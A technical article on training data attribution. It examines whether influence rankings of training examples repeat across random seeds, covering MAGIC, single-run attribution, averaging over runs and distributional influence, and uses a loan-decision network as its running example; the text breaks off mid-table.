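The training data included multiplications followed by additions, but never additions followed by multiplications. The test consisted of 200 problems in the missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, and the smaller one solved 189 by the end. Models trained only on web text solved none, so the skill must have come from the arithmetic in the training data.

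Lee and colleagues scored the training data in blocks of 512 tokens. Each token is roughly one character, so a block holds about five worked examples or seventeen primitive facts. They computed the scores with MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, which traces the loss on a query back through every step of one training run. Lee and colleagues then checked the scores by removing random sets of blocks, retraining from the same starting point with the same data order, and calculating the LDS.

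The method failed over a full run. The smaller model trained for 30,518 steps, and the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, but single-precision arithmetic can't represent numbers above about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the block scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each value came from only 12 retrainings, so a 95% interval around 0.217 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, which means the scores may have been useless or moderately good.

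A likely cause of the low LDS is that MAGIC assumes removing data has a linear effect, which becomes less accurate as small changes compound over thousands of steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors of methods that follow a training run step by step.

Attribution was much more accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued the larger model's training from four saved checkpoints, for 100 steps each, and scored only the blocks used in those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 in the window where the model began to solve problems and 0.99 in the other three. These values came from 48 retrainings per window, but all four checkpoints belonged to a single run. In the smaller model, at 256 blocks per step, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100-step windows to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400.

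Each validated window contained 25,600 blocks, while the whole training run used nearly six million, so a window explains only a small part of what a model learned. For a loan network, a list of influential files from such a window could show which files mattered in the last moments of training but would miss any file whose main effect came earlier.

### Rankings of single blocks did not repeat

Block rankings from smaller models with different seeds had rank correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped by about 5%, the amount expected by chance. If each score is the sum of a part shared by all runs and an independent part specific to one run, the correlation equals the shared part's fraction of the variance, so at most 8% of the variation between blocks would repeat with a new seed.

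Lee and colleagues don't say whether this comparison used validated windows or the failed full-run scores. If it used full-run scores, the low correlation would be little evidence about influence, because inaccurate scores can't be expected to agree. Their list of windows includes one pair that starts at step 2,755 with different seeds, but it's unclear whether the seed changed the whole run up to that step or only the training after it.

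In another comparison, four windows contained identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping (a small constant that keeps the optimiser's derivative finite). The correlations between their rankings of the blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Yet the LDS was 0.84 for a window with the alternative optimiser and 0.96 for one with damping, so a ranking can predict the results of retraining well in its own run and still be almost unrelated to the ranking from another run. The comparison didn't vary the seed, but if changing the optimiser is enough to reorder the blocks, changing the seed probably is too.

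The lists also depend on the query. Within a single window, rankings for eight different arithmetic problems had correlations between 0.08 and 0.42. When Lee and colleagues used fewer distinct calculations, so that each appeared 48 or 173 times instead of seven, the scores grew larger and agreed less between runs, which fits the earlier argument about redundant examples.

### Whole families did repeat

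To compare families, Lee and colleagues looked at the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful. A family's lift in either group is its share of that group divided by its share of all blocks, so chance would give a lift of 1. The table shows each family's helpful lift followed by its harmful lift for the larger model, in windows that began when the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems.

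| Family | 0 solved | 17 solved | 89 solved | 174 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.83 / 2.63 | 2.64 / 2.43 | 2.10 / 1.92 | 1.44 / 1.21 |
| Primitive facts | 2.13 / 2.15 | 2.14 / 2.16 | 2.40 / 2.48 | 1.63 / 1.61 |
| Verbal procedures | 0.96 / 1.07 | 1.21 / 1.23 | 1.15 / 1.16 | 0.89 / 0.82 |
| Code traces | 1.20 / 1.21 | 1.39 / 1.41 | 1.51 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| Web text | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.83 |

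Worked examples and primitive facts were overrepresented in every window, and the same pattern appeared with other seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. But each family's lift was nearly the same among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful, so the lift measures how strongly a family's blocks affect the loss, in either direction. Each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows.

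This explains how the pattern across families can repeat from run to run when individual blocks' scores don't. Suppose every block's score were a new random draw in each run from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve for arithmetic were 1.7 times as wide as the curve for web text. Web text would then have a lift of about 0.2 in every run and arithmetic about 1.8, close to the values in the first three windows, even though no block's score would repeat. The stable family pattern therefore doesn't show that any block has a stable influence, or that any family helps on average.

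Lee and colleagues tested whether each family helps by deleting the families one at a time. They started from the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 problems, left out 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained for eight passes through the rest. They used three seeds per family and compared the results with those from deleting 3,200 random blocks.

| Blocks deleted | Problems solved with each seed | Mean |
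|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148.0 |
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126.0 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139.0 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163.0 |

The results for each family are close together, and the damage from deleting the four arithmetic families follows the same order as their helpful lifts. But a random order of four families would match one time in 24. All the runs also started from the same checkpoint, so changing the seed didn't change the initial weights.

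The zeros for worked examples should also be interpreted cautiously, because this family was the only one in the test's format. Without it, the model may have been able to calculate but not to answer in the required way. Primitive facts are better evidence, because they share neither the test's format nor its chained calculations, and the model still solved 22 fewer problems when they were deleted. The gain from deleting web text may be due to the resulting rise in the share of arithmetic, from 50% to 57%, rather than to the web text itself.

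### Subject areas across pretraining runs

Studies of full pretraining also find patterns that repeat for groups. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, and PolyPythia, which repeats some of that training with other seeds. They measured how much each training step moves the weights towards the weights at the end of the same run:

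$$\mathrm{Cont}(B_t)=\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\theta_t$ are the weights before the step, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. They then divided each batch's contribution among its texts. This measures distance between weights rather than any change in the model's answers, so it isn't influence on a query.

They sorted the texts into 26 subject areas and tracked which areas supplied the texts with the highest and lowest contributions. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and computing contributed more later. They also compared three full training runs at each of two smaller sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, changing both the initial weights and the data order between runs. The patterns were broadly similar across seeds, except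 in one 410-million-parameter run that had failed to learn properly.

At 160 million parameters, they also varied the initial weights and the data order separately. Changing only the initial weights made almost no difference, and changing only the data order made slightly more. For most of the methods that K and Søgaard tested on small image networks, the initial weights had mattered more than the data order.

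This is good evidence that broad patterns can survive a complete retraining, but it doesn't show how stable any single text's contribution is. Nishida and colleagues compared smoothed curves by eye and didn't measure how closely each text's contribution agreed across seeds. The pattern also didn't hold at every model size. The share of science and computing texts among the lowest contributors rose during training at 160 million parameters but fell at 410 million.

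The pattern also depended on what was being measured. The shift from literature to science didn't consistently appear with a score similar to TracIn, based on the loss on texts about one subject. An explanation in terms of subject areas is therefore specific to a target, just like one in terms of individual texts.

### Grouping by origin in a tabular model

In some systems, grouping makes only a small difference. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, studied a tabular foundation model, which predicts the missing labels in a new table from its labelled rows without further training. The model learned from 5,000 synthetic tables, and the generator recorded how it had made each one, for instance whether it had deleted values or added a misleading shortcut. The researchers scored each synthetic table's influence on the model's average performance on 22 real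 datasets, then averaged the scores over tables of the same origin.

| Method | Correlation for single tables | Correlation for origins |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, a gradient-based method, along with their tests of the LDS. The correlations are between rankings from what Bouadi and colleagues call "seed and checkpoint variants", which they don't separate. Their introduction also gives 0.82 and 0.86 for what appears to be the comparison in the first row, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

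Grouping raises a correlation only if the groups really differ in their average influence. If someone sorted the 5,000 tables into random groups, averaging would shrink the real differences between groups along with the noise, and a correlation of 0.85 would stay near 0.85. The small gains suggest that origin explains little of a table's influence on general performance. Agreement improved for all four methods, but they may share the same chance effects of training, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Even with a correlation of 0.85, the short lists of top examples can be very different, as in the earlier example with the top twelve loan files.

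### A report of stable rankings

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached a more favourable conclusion about single examples. They traced induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated patterns, back to the training data. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. The researchers applied influence functions to the weights of one head to score about a million pieces of text that the model was trained on while the head was forming.

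In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe the top of the ranking as "highly consistent" across random seeds. They attribute the differences between seeds to "incidental randomness in the pipeline", but do not specify whether they retrained the model. The pipeline also generates random sequences to test the head and estimates the Hessian from a random sample of the training data. If the seed changed only these steps, the agreement shows that the scores are repeatable for one fixed model, but a newly trained model could still give a different ranking.

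The removal experiments don't show whether the influential texts would change with the seed, because they kept the seeds and data order of the original Pythia runs. Leaving out the highest-ranked texts, up to 10% of the total, delayed the head's development, while leaving out random texts had little effect. But the head eventually reached a similar strength, and it continued to develop even when 95% of the texts in part of the run were left out at random. There may be no small set of texts that the head needs in order to form.

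Other results suggest that the kind of text matters more than the particular texts. Texts ranked as highly influential often contained repetitive code or mathematical markup. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential texts from one part of training with influential texts from another, the induction head formed about as well. They also used patterns found with a 14-million-parameter model to generate artificial texts, which they added to the training data of a 160-million-parameter model. This raised the larger model's induction score after the same amount of training from 0.508 to 0.558. Texts generated from patterns found with the larger model itself raised it only to 0.521.

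### Reinforcement learning and fresh samples

In online reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own answers and receives a reward for each, so changing the seed also changes the training data. Two runs therefore have no common list of answers to rank. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) compared verdicts instead, using evaluation software called BehaviorTrace. The experiment rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After three training runs that differed only in their seed, the model did so in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

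Nautiyal then checked whether gradients could distinguish answers with the nonsense word from answers without it. The training logs didn't contain the original answers, so the check used new answers from a checkpoint of each run. The table gives the probability, corrected for the answers' fluency, that a score ranks an answer with the word above one without it. Chance is 0.5. "Direction" scores an answer by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient for producing the word. "Size" uses only the gradient's length and no information about the behaviour. Brackets show 95% intervals.

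| Training run | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) |
| Seed 1 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) |
| Seed 2 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Someone who saw only seed 1 would conclude that direction worked and size didn't, while the seed 0 results suggest the opposite. Sampling noise is a possible cause, as well as the training run. A new set of answers from the same seed 1 checkpoint gave 0.526 for direction, down from 0.624 and no longer clearly above chance. That drop is less than two standard errors if both sets are equally precise, so the conclusion changed largely because the result was near the threshold. Nautiyal concludes that two sets of answers per checkpoint aren't enough to separate sampling noise from differences between training runs.

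Two results repeated in direction but not in size. The gradient for the nonsense word alone aligned with the target on all three seeds, with cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without any of the answers that had received the extra reward lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The researcher had planted this cause, so the experiment shows that the group as a whole mattered, but it does not show that an attribution method could have found it.

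### How much the meaning of "seed" explains

The studies use the word "seed" for different changes, as the table shows.

| Study | What changed | What was the unit? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Training seed, extent unclear | Block of text | Correlation 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Nishida and colleagues | Full pretraining: weights, data order or both | Subject area | Similar curves, except in a failed run |
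| Bouadi and colleagues | Seeds and checkpoints together | Table; origin | Correlation 0.85; 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Unspecified randomness in the pipeline | Piece of text | "Highly consistent" |
| Nautiyal | Full reinforcement-learning run; fresh answers | Verdict on a method | Changed in both cases |

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in what each study changed. Two checkpoints from the end of one run have almost the same weights and should give similar rankings. Nishida and colleagues measured a related effect by replacing the final weights in their formula with those of an earlier checkpoint. Using the checkpoint from step 140,000 of 143,000 hardly changed the ranking of texts (a correlation of 0.997), but using the one from step 120,000 lowered the correlation to 0.57. If most of the variants in the tabular study were late checkpoints, its correlation of 0.85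 would be compatible with much lower agreement between separately trained models.

The studies also differ in other ways that affect stability. The tabular model processed each table about 24 times, so the effects of data order could partly average out, while the arithmetic windows used each block only twice. The tabular scores were for average performance on 22 datasets, while the arithmetic scores were for single problems. MAGIC follows every step of a run, like the version of TracIn that K and Søgaard found more sensitive to data order, whereas influence functions use only a trained model's weights.

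The available comparisons can't separate these causes. An experiment could do so by keeping the model, data, query and method fixed while changing the initial weights, data order, checkpoint and evaluation sample one at a time. The low correlations for arithmetic blocks are strong evidence that instability isn't limited to small image classifiers, but they don't show how unstable rankings are in much larger language models.

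### Naming a source instead of examples

A lender could report the influence of groups of files instead of a list of influential files that changes with the seed. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 files come from one branch. The lender could train several networks without those files and several more without 2,000 random files, then report whether the first set of networks approves the applicant more often. The random deletions are necessary because losing any 2,000 files might change the decision. The lender should also choose the groups before looking at the scores, since some grouping will nearly always look important by chance.

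The answer "files from the northern branch" would probably be easier to reproduce than a list of twelve files, but less useful to the applicant because it names no specific file to check for errors. The branch may have 1,990 correct records and ten false ones, and deleting all 2,000 would remove far more evidence than the complaint justifies.

Examples in the same group can differ greatly in influence. Among synthetic tables with a planted shortcut, Bouadi and colleagues removed either the highest-ranked ones or the same number at random. Performance on a test of the shortcut fell by 0.043 after the targeted removal and by 0.016 after the random one. Attributing the performance to the shortcut alone would miss this difference. A group's average can also hide opposing effects. For example, blocks from the arithmetic families were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful.

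The label on a group may not describe what makes it influential. For example, worked examples taught the format of the test as well as arithmetic, and files from the northern branch might matter because that branch served mostly farmers. The lender could test this by deleting farmers' files from all branches. Larger groups make the explanation more stable across seeds but less informative about which files matter. At the extreme, a single group of all 50,000 files gives the same explanation for every seed.

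Groups of training examples are useful to people who make decisions about whole sources. A developer choosing a mixture of training text can act on the finding that primitive facts help, and a regulator can ask the lender to stop using one branch's records. Smaller groups may be a better compromise for the applicant, who can still read every file if the lender reports a set of near-identical loan files as one item.

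## Holding the seed fixed to explain one training run

The analyst can study individual files, rather than groups, by removing the variation between runs. For this single-run attribution, the analyst fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice at the values the lender used to train the deployed network. The margin then depends only on the files, and the seed no longer contributes to the error.

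*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, says researchers often confuse the question of what shaped one training run with the question of what would happen if they reshuffled the data and retrained. The answers can differ because data tend to influence a model more if they come later in training.

### An example with two files

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, which starts at 0 and is also its margin for rejecting the applicant. Each training step uses one file and moves the margin halfway towards that file's target. File A records a default and has a target of 4, while file B records a repaid loan and has a target of −4. If B comes first, the margin moves from 0 to −2 and then to 1, so the network rejects the applicant. If A comes first, the margin moves to 2 and then to −1, so the network approves the applicant.

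Once the order is fixed, each file has a definite effect. In the run that starts with B, leaving out A gives a final margin of −2, so $\{A\}$ is the minimal removal set for the rejection. In the run that starts with A, the minimal removal set for the approval is $\{B\}$. Each answer is correct only for its own order.

### Why the analyst sets a weight to zero

Deleting a training example would also change the batches, so the analyst leaves it in place and multiplies its loss by a data weight of zero. *Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) compared the two kinds of removal in a language model with 160 million parameters. One version kept the original batches and replaced each removed example with a dummy text of weight zero. The other deleted the examples and repacked the rest into new batches. The final model weights differed in all four removal tests, although both versions trained on the same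 remaining examples.

Giving an example zero weight doesn't fully specify how it is removed. If the loss is averaged over a batch of eight and one example is dropped from the average, each of the other seven counts for a seventh instead of an eighth, or 14% more. X avoids this by summing the losses instead of averaging them. A zero-weighted example can also affect the others through batch normalisation, which rescales an image's features using statistics from the whole batch. Replacing the example with a dummy doesn't remove that connection, so anyone who repeats the calculation needs to know exactly how the example was removed.

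### Differentiating through a training run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, estimates the effect of these removals without retraining for each one. It treats the output $f$ as a function of all the data weights $w_i$, which equal 1 in the original run, and approximates it with a straight line:

$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i \beta_i\,(w_i-1),\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=\mathbf 1}$$

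Removing a set $R$ of training examples changes their weights from 1 to 0, so the predicted output is $f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in R}\beta_i$. Classical influence functions use the same expansion but derive $\beta_i$ from the finished model, using assumptions that neural networks rarely meet. MAGIC calculates $\beta_i$ by working backwards through the steps of the actual training run.

In the toy run that starts with B, the calculation begins with the second step, where file A moved the margin by 3, from −2 to 1. Lowering A's data weight would shrink that movement in proportion, so $\beta_A=3$. The second step also halves any earlier change in the margin, because it moves the margin halfway to a fixed target. File B moved the margin by −2 in the first step, and half of that change remains, so $\beta_B=-1$.

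The line correctly predicts a margin of −2 without A and 2 without B. Without both files it predicts $1-3+1=-1$, but the true margin is 0 because the network has learned nothing. The error arises because A's effect depends on the margin after training on B, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that dependence.

In a real network, the backward pass covers thousands of steps and adds up a file's contributions from every pass through the data in which it appears. It also needs the optimiser's state at every step, and storing all of these states would take too much space. MAGIC therefore uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY stores a few states and recreates the others by repeating stretches of training. This works only if training is deterministic. For a run of 600 steps split repeatedly into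 25 segments, REPLAY would keep about 50 states and perform about three times the original number of training steps, plus the differentiation.

Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, each MAGIC query takes as much computation as three to five training runs. For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC, an efficient version of influence functions, were 20 to 100 times slower for one query, but their running time hardly grows with the number of queries. The lender could use MAGIC to explain one disputed rejection, but explaining 1,000 would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

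### Training has to be smooth

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a file's weight, but removing the file changes its weight from 1 to 0. The derivative is useful for predicting the effect of removal only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Doubling a small change should then roughly double its effect.

Ordinary training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often gave infinite derivatives. For a small image network, they made training smoother by widening the network, moving batch normalisation ahead of the activation functions and scaling down the final output. The smoothest versions were only slightly less accurate than the most accurate ones.

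The optimiser can also cause problems. AdamW, which most language models use, divides each update by the square root of $v$, a running average of squared gradients. The slope of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is 500,000 when $v=10^{-12}$. Adding $10^{-6}$ under the root lowers the slope to about 500. In the smaller arithmetic model that Lee and colleagues studied, this addition gave accurate scores over a short window. Without it, the scores were infinite or undefined. When they added $10^{-4}$ instead, the model never learned arithmetic.

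The lender has to make these changes before training. A smoother network trained after the complaint would be a different network, so explaining its output wouldn't explain the original decision. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point and attributing only what follows. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 600 steps, so this would leave out much of the training.

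### Tests on random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the LDS, giving random parts of the training data weight zero and keeping everything else fixed. They used ResNet-9, a small image network, on 50 CIFAR-10 test images. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instructions and measured its loss on 32 exam questions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's average LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. On Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

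MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same graph. The LDS doesn't depend on scale, but an analyst needs the right scale to work out how many files to remove.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 arises partly because the test measures influence in a single run rather than average influence across runs. If the influences in two runs have a correlation of 0.06, within the range Lee and colleagues found for blocks of text, even the exact average influences would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.06}$, or 0.24, with those in a single run. A method designed to predict the average could therefore score poorly here even if it predicted the average well.

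Following the training steps does seem to help, though. Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC with gradient dot products from the starting checkpoint of the same short window, so both methods had information about that run. Over six windows, the LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 for the dot products and between 0.57 and 0.99 for MAGIC. But MAGIC's scores failed over a full pretraining run, so its success on CIFAR-10 and in fine-tuning doesn't extend to every length of training.

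### A set chosen to flip the prediction

These tests removed random images, whose effects on the margin largely cancel out. An analyst who wants to flip a prediction would remove only images that raise the margin. If all effects were equal in size, removing 500 such images from CIFAR-10, or 1% of the data, would shift the margin about 22 times as far as removing 500 random ones typically does, which is far outside the range the tests covered.

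The straight line becomes less accurate as the change grows. Ilyas and Engstrom found that correlations fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, even when they removed it at random. An analyst can compare the change needed to flip the decision with the changes in the test. If random removals typically moved the applicant's margin by 0.05 and the margin is 0.7, good predictions in the test are weak evidence about whether removing the chosen files will flip the decision.

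Selecting the top-ranked examples adds another error, because the highest scores are more likely than the rest to be overestimates. The combined effect of these examples will therefore tend to be smaller than predicted. Redundant files cause the opposite problem, since removing two copies together can have a far larger effect than predicted from their separate scores.

*Datamodels* tested chosen sets as well as random ones. For each test image, it removed the training images with the highest or lowest weights and compared the predicted margins with the results of retraining. Single-run methods need the same kind of test, which takes only one retraining run for a single complaint. The analyst gives the twelve files weight zero, retrains with the original seed and checks the decision. If training has no randomness, that run shows whether removing the files changes the decision. If the network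 still rejects the applicant, the analyst can recalculate the influences with the twelve files already at zero and extend the set.

### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues studied related methods that follow a training run but use more approximations than MAGIC. They measured the effect of removing one example from one training step and sorted the errors into three kinds. The first arises because the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, and the second because it approximates a curve with a straight line. The third comes from rounding and varying hardware behaviour, and was comparatively small in their experiments.

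The worst mismatch was that existing formulas assumed the optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even for models trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's running averages. The table gives the rank correlation of the new and older formulas' predictions with the effects they measured by retraining, at the highest and lowest learning rates for each model.

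| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
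| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correct formula helped in every row, but some estimates were still poor. For the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, it raised the correlation sixfold, but only to 0.09. A high learning rate makes each step larger, so a straight-line approximation fits it less well, and the errors build up over later steps. Estimates were therefore much more accurate for examples near the end of training than for early ones.

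Deng and colleagues also give a formula that predicts which examples will have large errors, using only information from the original run. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors in the estimated weights. An analyst could use it to decide which examples to check first by retraining.

For choosing training data, Deng and colleagues recommend matching the formula to the optimiser and looking only a few steps ahead. In one experiment, the best horizon grew from 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 to 25 steps at 0.0001. The applicant can't accept such a short horizon, because a file from the first day of training may have mattered. Deng and colleagues leave open how far their analysis applies to MAGIC, which avoids the optimiser mismatch by differentiating the real updates but also relies on a linear approximation.

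### The content of a file or a small disturbance

Even an exact answer for a single run can be hard to interpret. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of single examples exactly, by retraining. They trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, using eight seeds. For each seed, they trained one unaltered model and three in which they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. Until that step, each altered model had the same weights as the unaltered model with its seed.

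Two of the replacements contained fluent passages. Fifty steps later, for all eight seeds, models that had seen one of these passages predicted it slightly better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, and they detected no change in performance on other text. But the final weights of an altered model and its twin were 44% as far apart as those of two models with different seeds.

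Replacing one row had therefore moved the weights a long way without leaving a detectable trace of what the row contained. If the applicant's margin is close to zero, such a change might flip the decision regardless of what the file contains. The analyst can check this by giving weight zero to twelve random files, retraining with the same seed, and repeating with other random sets of twelve. If many of these runs also approve the applicant, the original twelve files were not special, even though removing them would have changed the outcome.

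### When this is the right answer

Single-run attribution suits disputes about what a particular network did, such as rejecting the applicant. An outside auditor who has the seed, code and data order can repeat the lender's calculation and get the same set of influential examples, provided the search handles ties the same way.

The set of influential examples still applies only to that run, and retraining with a new seed may give a different set. A lender who can choose the seed could therefore train several equally accurate networks and deploy the one with the least embarrassing explanation. Publishing the seed before training would make that harder.

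Fixing the run has another, less obvious limit when the network helps create its own training data. Suppose a lender uses a network to approve loans. It learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. If it trains the network further on those loans, removing an early file could have changed later approvals, and therefore which repayment records exist. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes replaying the recorded data from letting the altered model collect new data. Giving an example zero weight measures only its effect under replay, and Rege describes a case in which the two effects have opposite signs.

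### What the lender must record

The seed alone isn't enough to repeat a run. The records that X uses, together with the data and code, amount to this list:

- the files in each batch, in order
- the random seed for each batch
- the learning rate and step number, and where each update to the weights took place
- checkpoints that include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights
- the exact versions of the data, code, software libraries and hardware, and the number format

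Most of this takes little space. X stores 32 bytes per batch, plus the list of examples. If the lender passed through its 50,000 files ten times in batches of 100, the 32-byte records would take 160 kilobytes and the list of file numbers a few megabytes. The checkpoints would take much more.

With such records, X reproduced runs of a model with 2.8 billion parameters bit for bit, both with all the data and with a random 5% given zero weight. Those runs used a single graphics processor and a fixed software environment. *eTracer* (2026), a paper on matching text to evidence, also reports identical losses and final weights across repeated runs with every seed fixed and the software's deterministic settings turned on. This claim covers only matching hardware, so the lender may need to keep an old machine, or access to one, for as long as applicants can complain.

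Checkpoints save time only if the chosen files first appear late in training. The earliest of twelve random files will appear, on average, about a thirteenth of the way through the first pass. In a run with ten passes, the analyst would then have to repeat more than 99% of the training.

The lender generally can't reconstruct these records after training an ordinary network. It also has to keep the customer files, which may conflict with a customer's request to erase one. Replacing the erased file with a dummy of weight zero lets the lender train as if the file had never counted, but nobody can replay the training run behind the applicant's rejection without the original file.

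## Averaging over many training runs

An analyst who can't repeat the training run behind the applicant's rejection can still train new networks with other seeds and average each file's influence over them. This average estimates expected influence, so it describes the lender's training procedure rather than the particular network that made the decision. It is useful only if it is stable enough that a second analyst who trains another group of networks gets roughly the same ranking of files.

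### Two groups of 20 networks

K and Søgaard ran this check on their handwritten characters. They trained 20 networks with different initial weights and data orders, averaged each training image's scores over them, and did the same with 20 other networks. For each of the 200 test images, they then measured the overlap between the top tenths of the two averaged rankings. The table compares these overlaps with those between pairs of single networks. All figures are percentages, and the overlap expected by chance is 10%.

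| Method | MNIST: single networks | MNIST: averages of 20 | CoMNIST: single networks | CoMNIST: averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17.5 | 25.8 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Influence functions | 28.9 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| TracIn, ideal version | 21.9 | 18.6 | 23.2 | 38.4 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 62.4 | 81.7 | 61.2 | 83.0 |
| Representer points | 67.5 | 93.5 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Gradient dot product | 57.8 | 87.3 | 64.5 | 77.9 |
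| Gradient cosine | 62.2 | 89.4 | 35.2 | 62.1 |

Averaging helped most where single networks already agreed fairly well, and it did little for leave-one-out influence or influence functions. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part common to all runs and some independent noise, and that the scores from two single runs have correlation $r$. Averages over $M$ runs then have correlation

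$$r_M=\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}$$

For representer points on the digits, $r$ was 0.896, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.994 for averages of 20 networks. K and Søgaard measured 0.995. For leave-one-out influence on the letters, $r$ was only 0.004. The formula gives 0.07 for averages of 20, but the measured correlation was 0.007. Based on the formula, reaching 0.9 would require averaging about 2,200 networks, each with about 800 retrainings to leave out every image in turn.

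For leave-one-out influence on the digits, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.86, but K and Søgaard measured 0.595. Perhaps a few runs with very large scores dominated the averages, or the single-run correlation varied a lot between test images. With the ideal version of TracIn, averaging raised the correlation on the digits from 0.41 to 0.67, but the overlap fell slightly. Rankings that agreed only on the class of each image would overlap by about 20%, so averaging may have brought out little more than the difference between zeros and ones.

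Averaging also can't fix a method that measures the wrong thing. Every averaged method passed the poisoning test on the digits, but influence functions, the gradient dot product and representer points all failed it on the letters, even though the averages for representer points overlapped by more than 80%.

### Influence on a distribution

An average says nothing about how much the outcome varies between runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a trained network as a random draw and ask how removing data changes the whole distribution of possible networks. Let $P_S$ be the distribution of the margin over seeds after training on dataset $S$. The distributional influence of a set $R$ is

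$$\Delta\big(P_S,\;P_{S\setminus R}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is any chosen measure of the difference between two distributions. The difference between the means gives the expected influence. The increase in variance shows whether removing $R$ makes the outcome less predictable. The Wasserstein distance responds to any change in the distribution, including its shape. To calculate it from two equally large groups of runs, sort the margins in each group, pair them off in order, and take the square root of the average squared difference.

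Suppose four networks trained on all the lender's files reject the applicant. The analyst then retrains four times without file P and four times without file Q.

| Training data | Margins for rejection | Mean | Variance | Wasserstein distance from all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Without P | −0.4, 0.1, 0.7, 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.365 | 0.45 |
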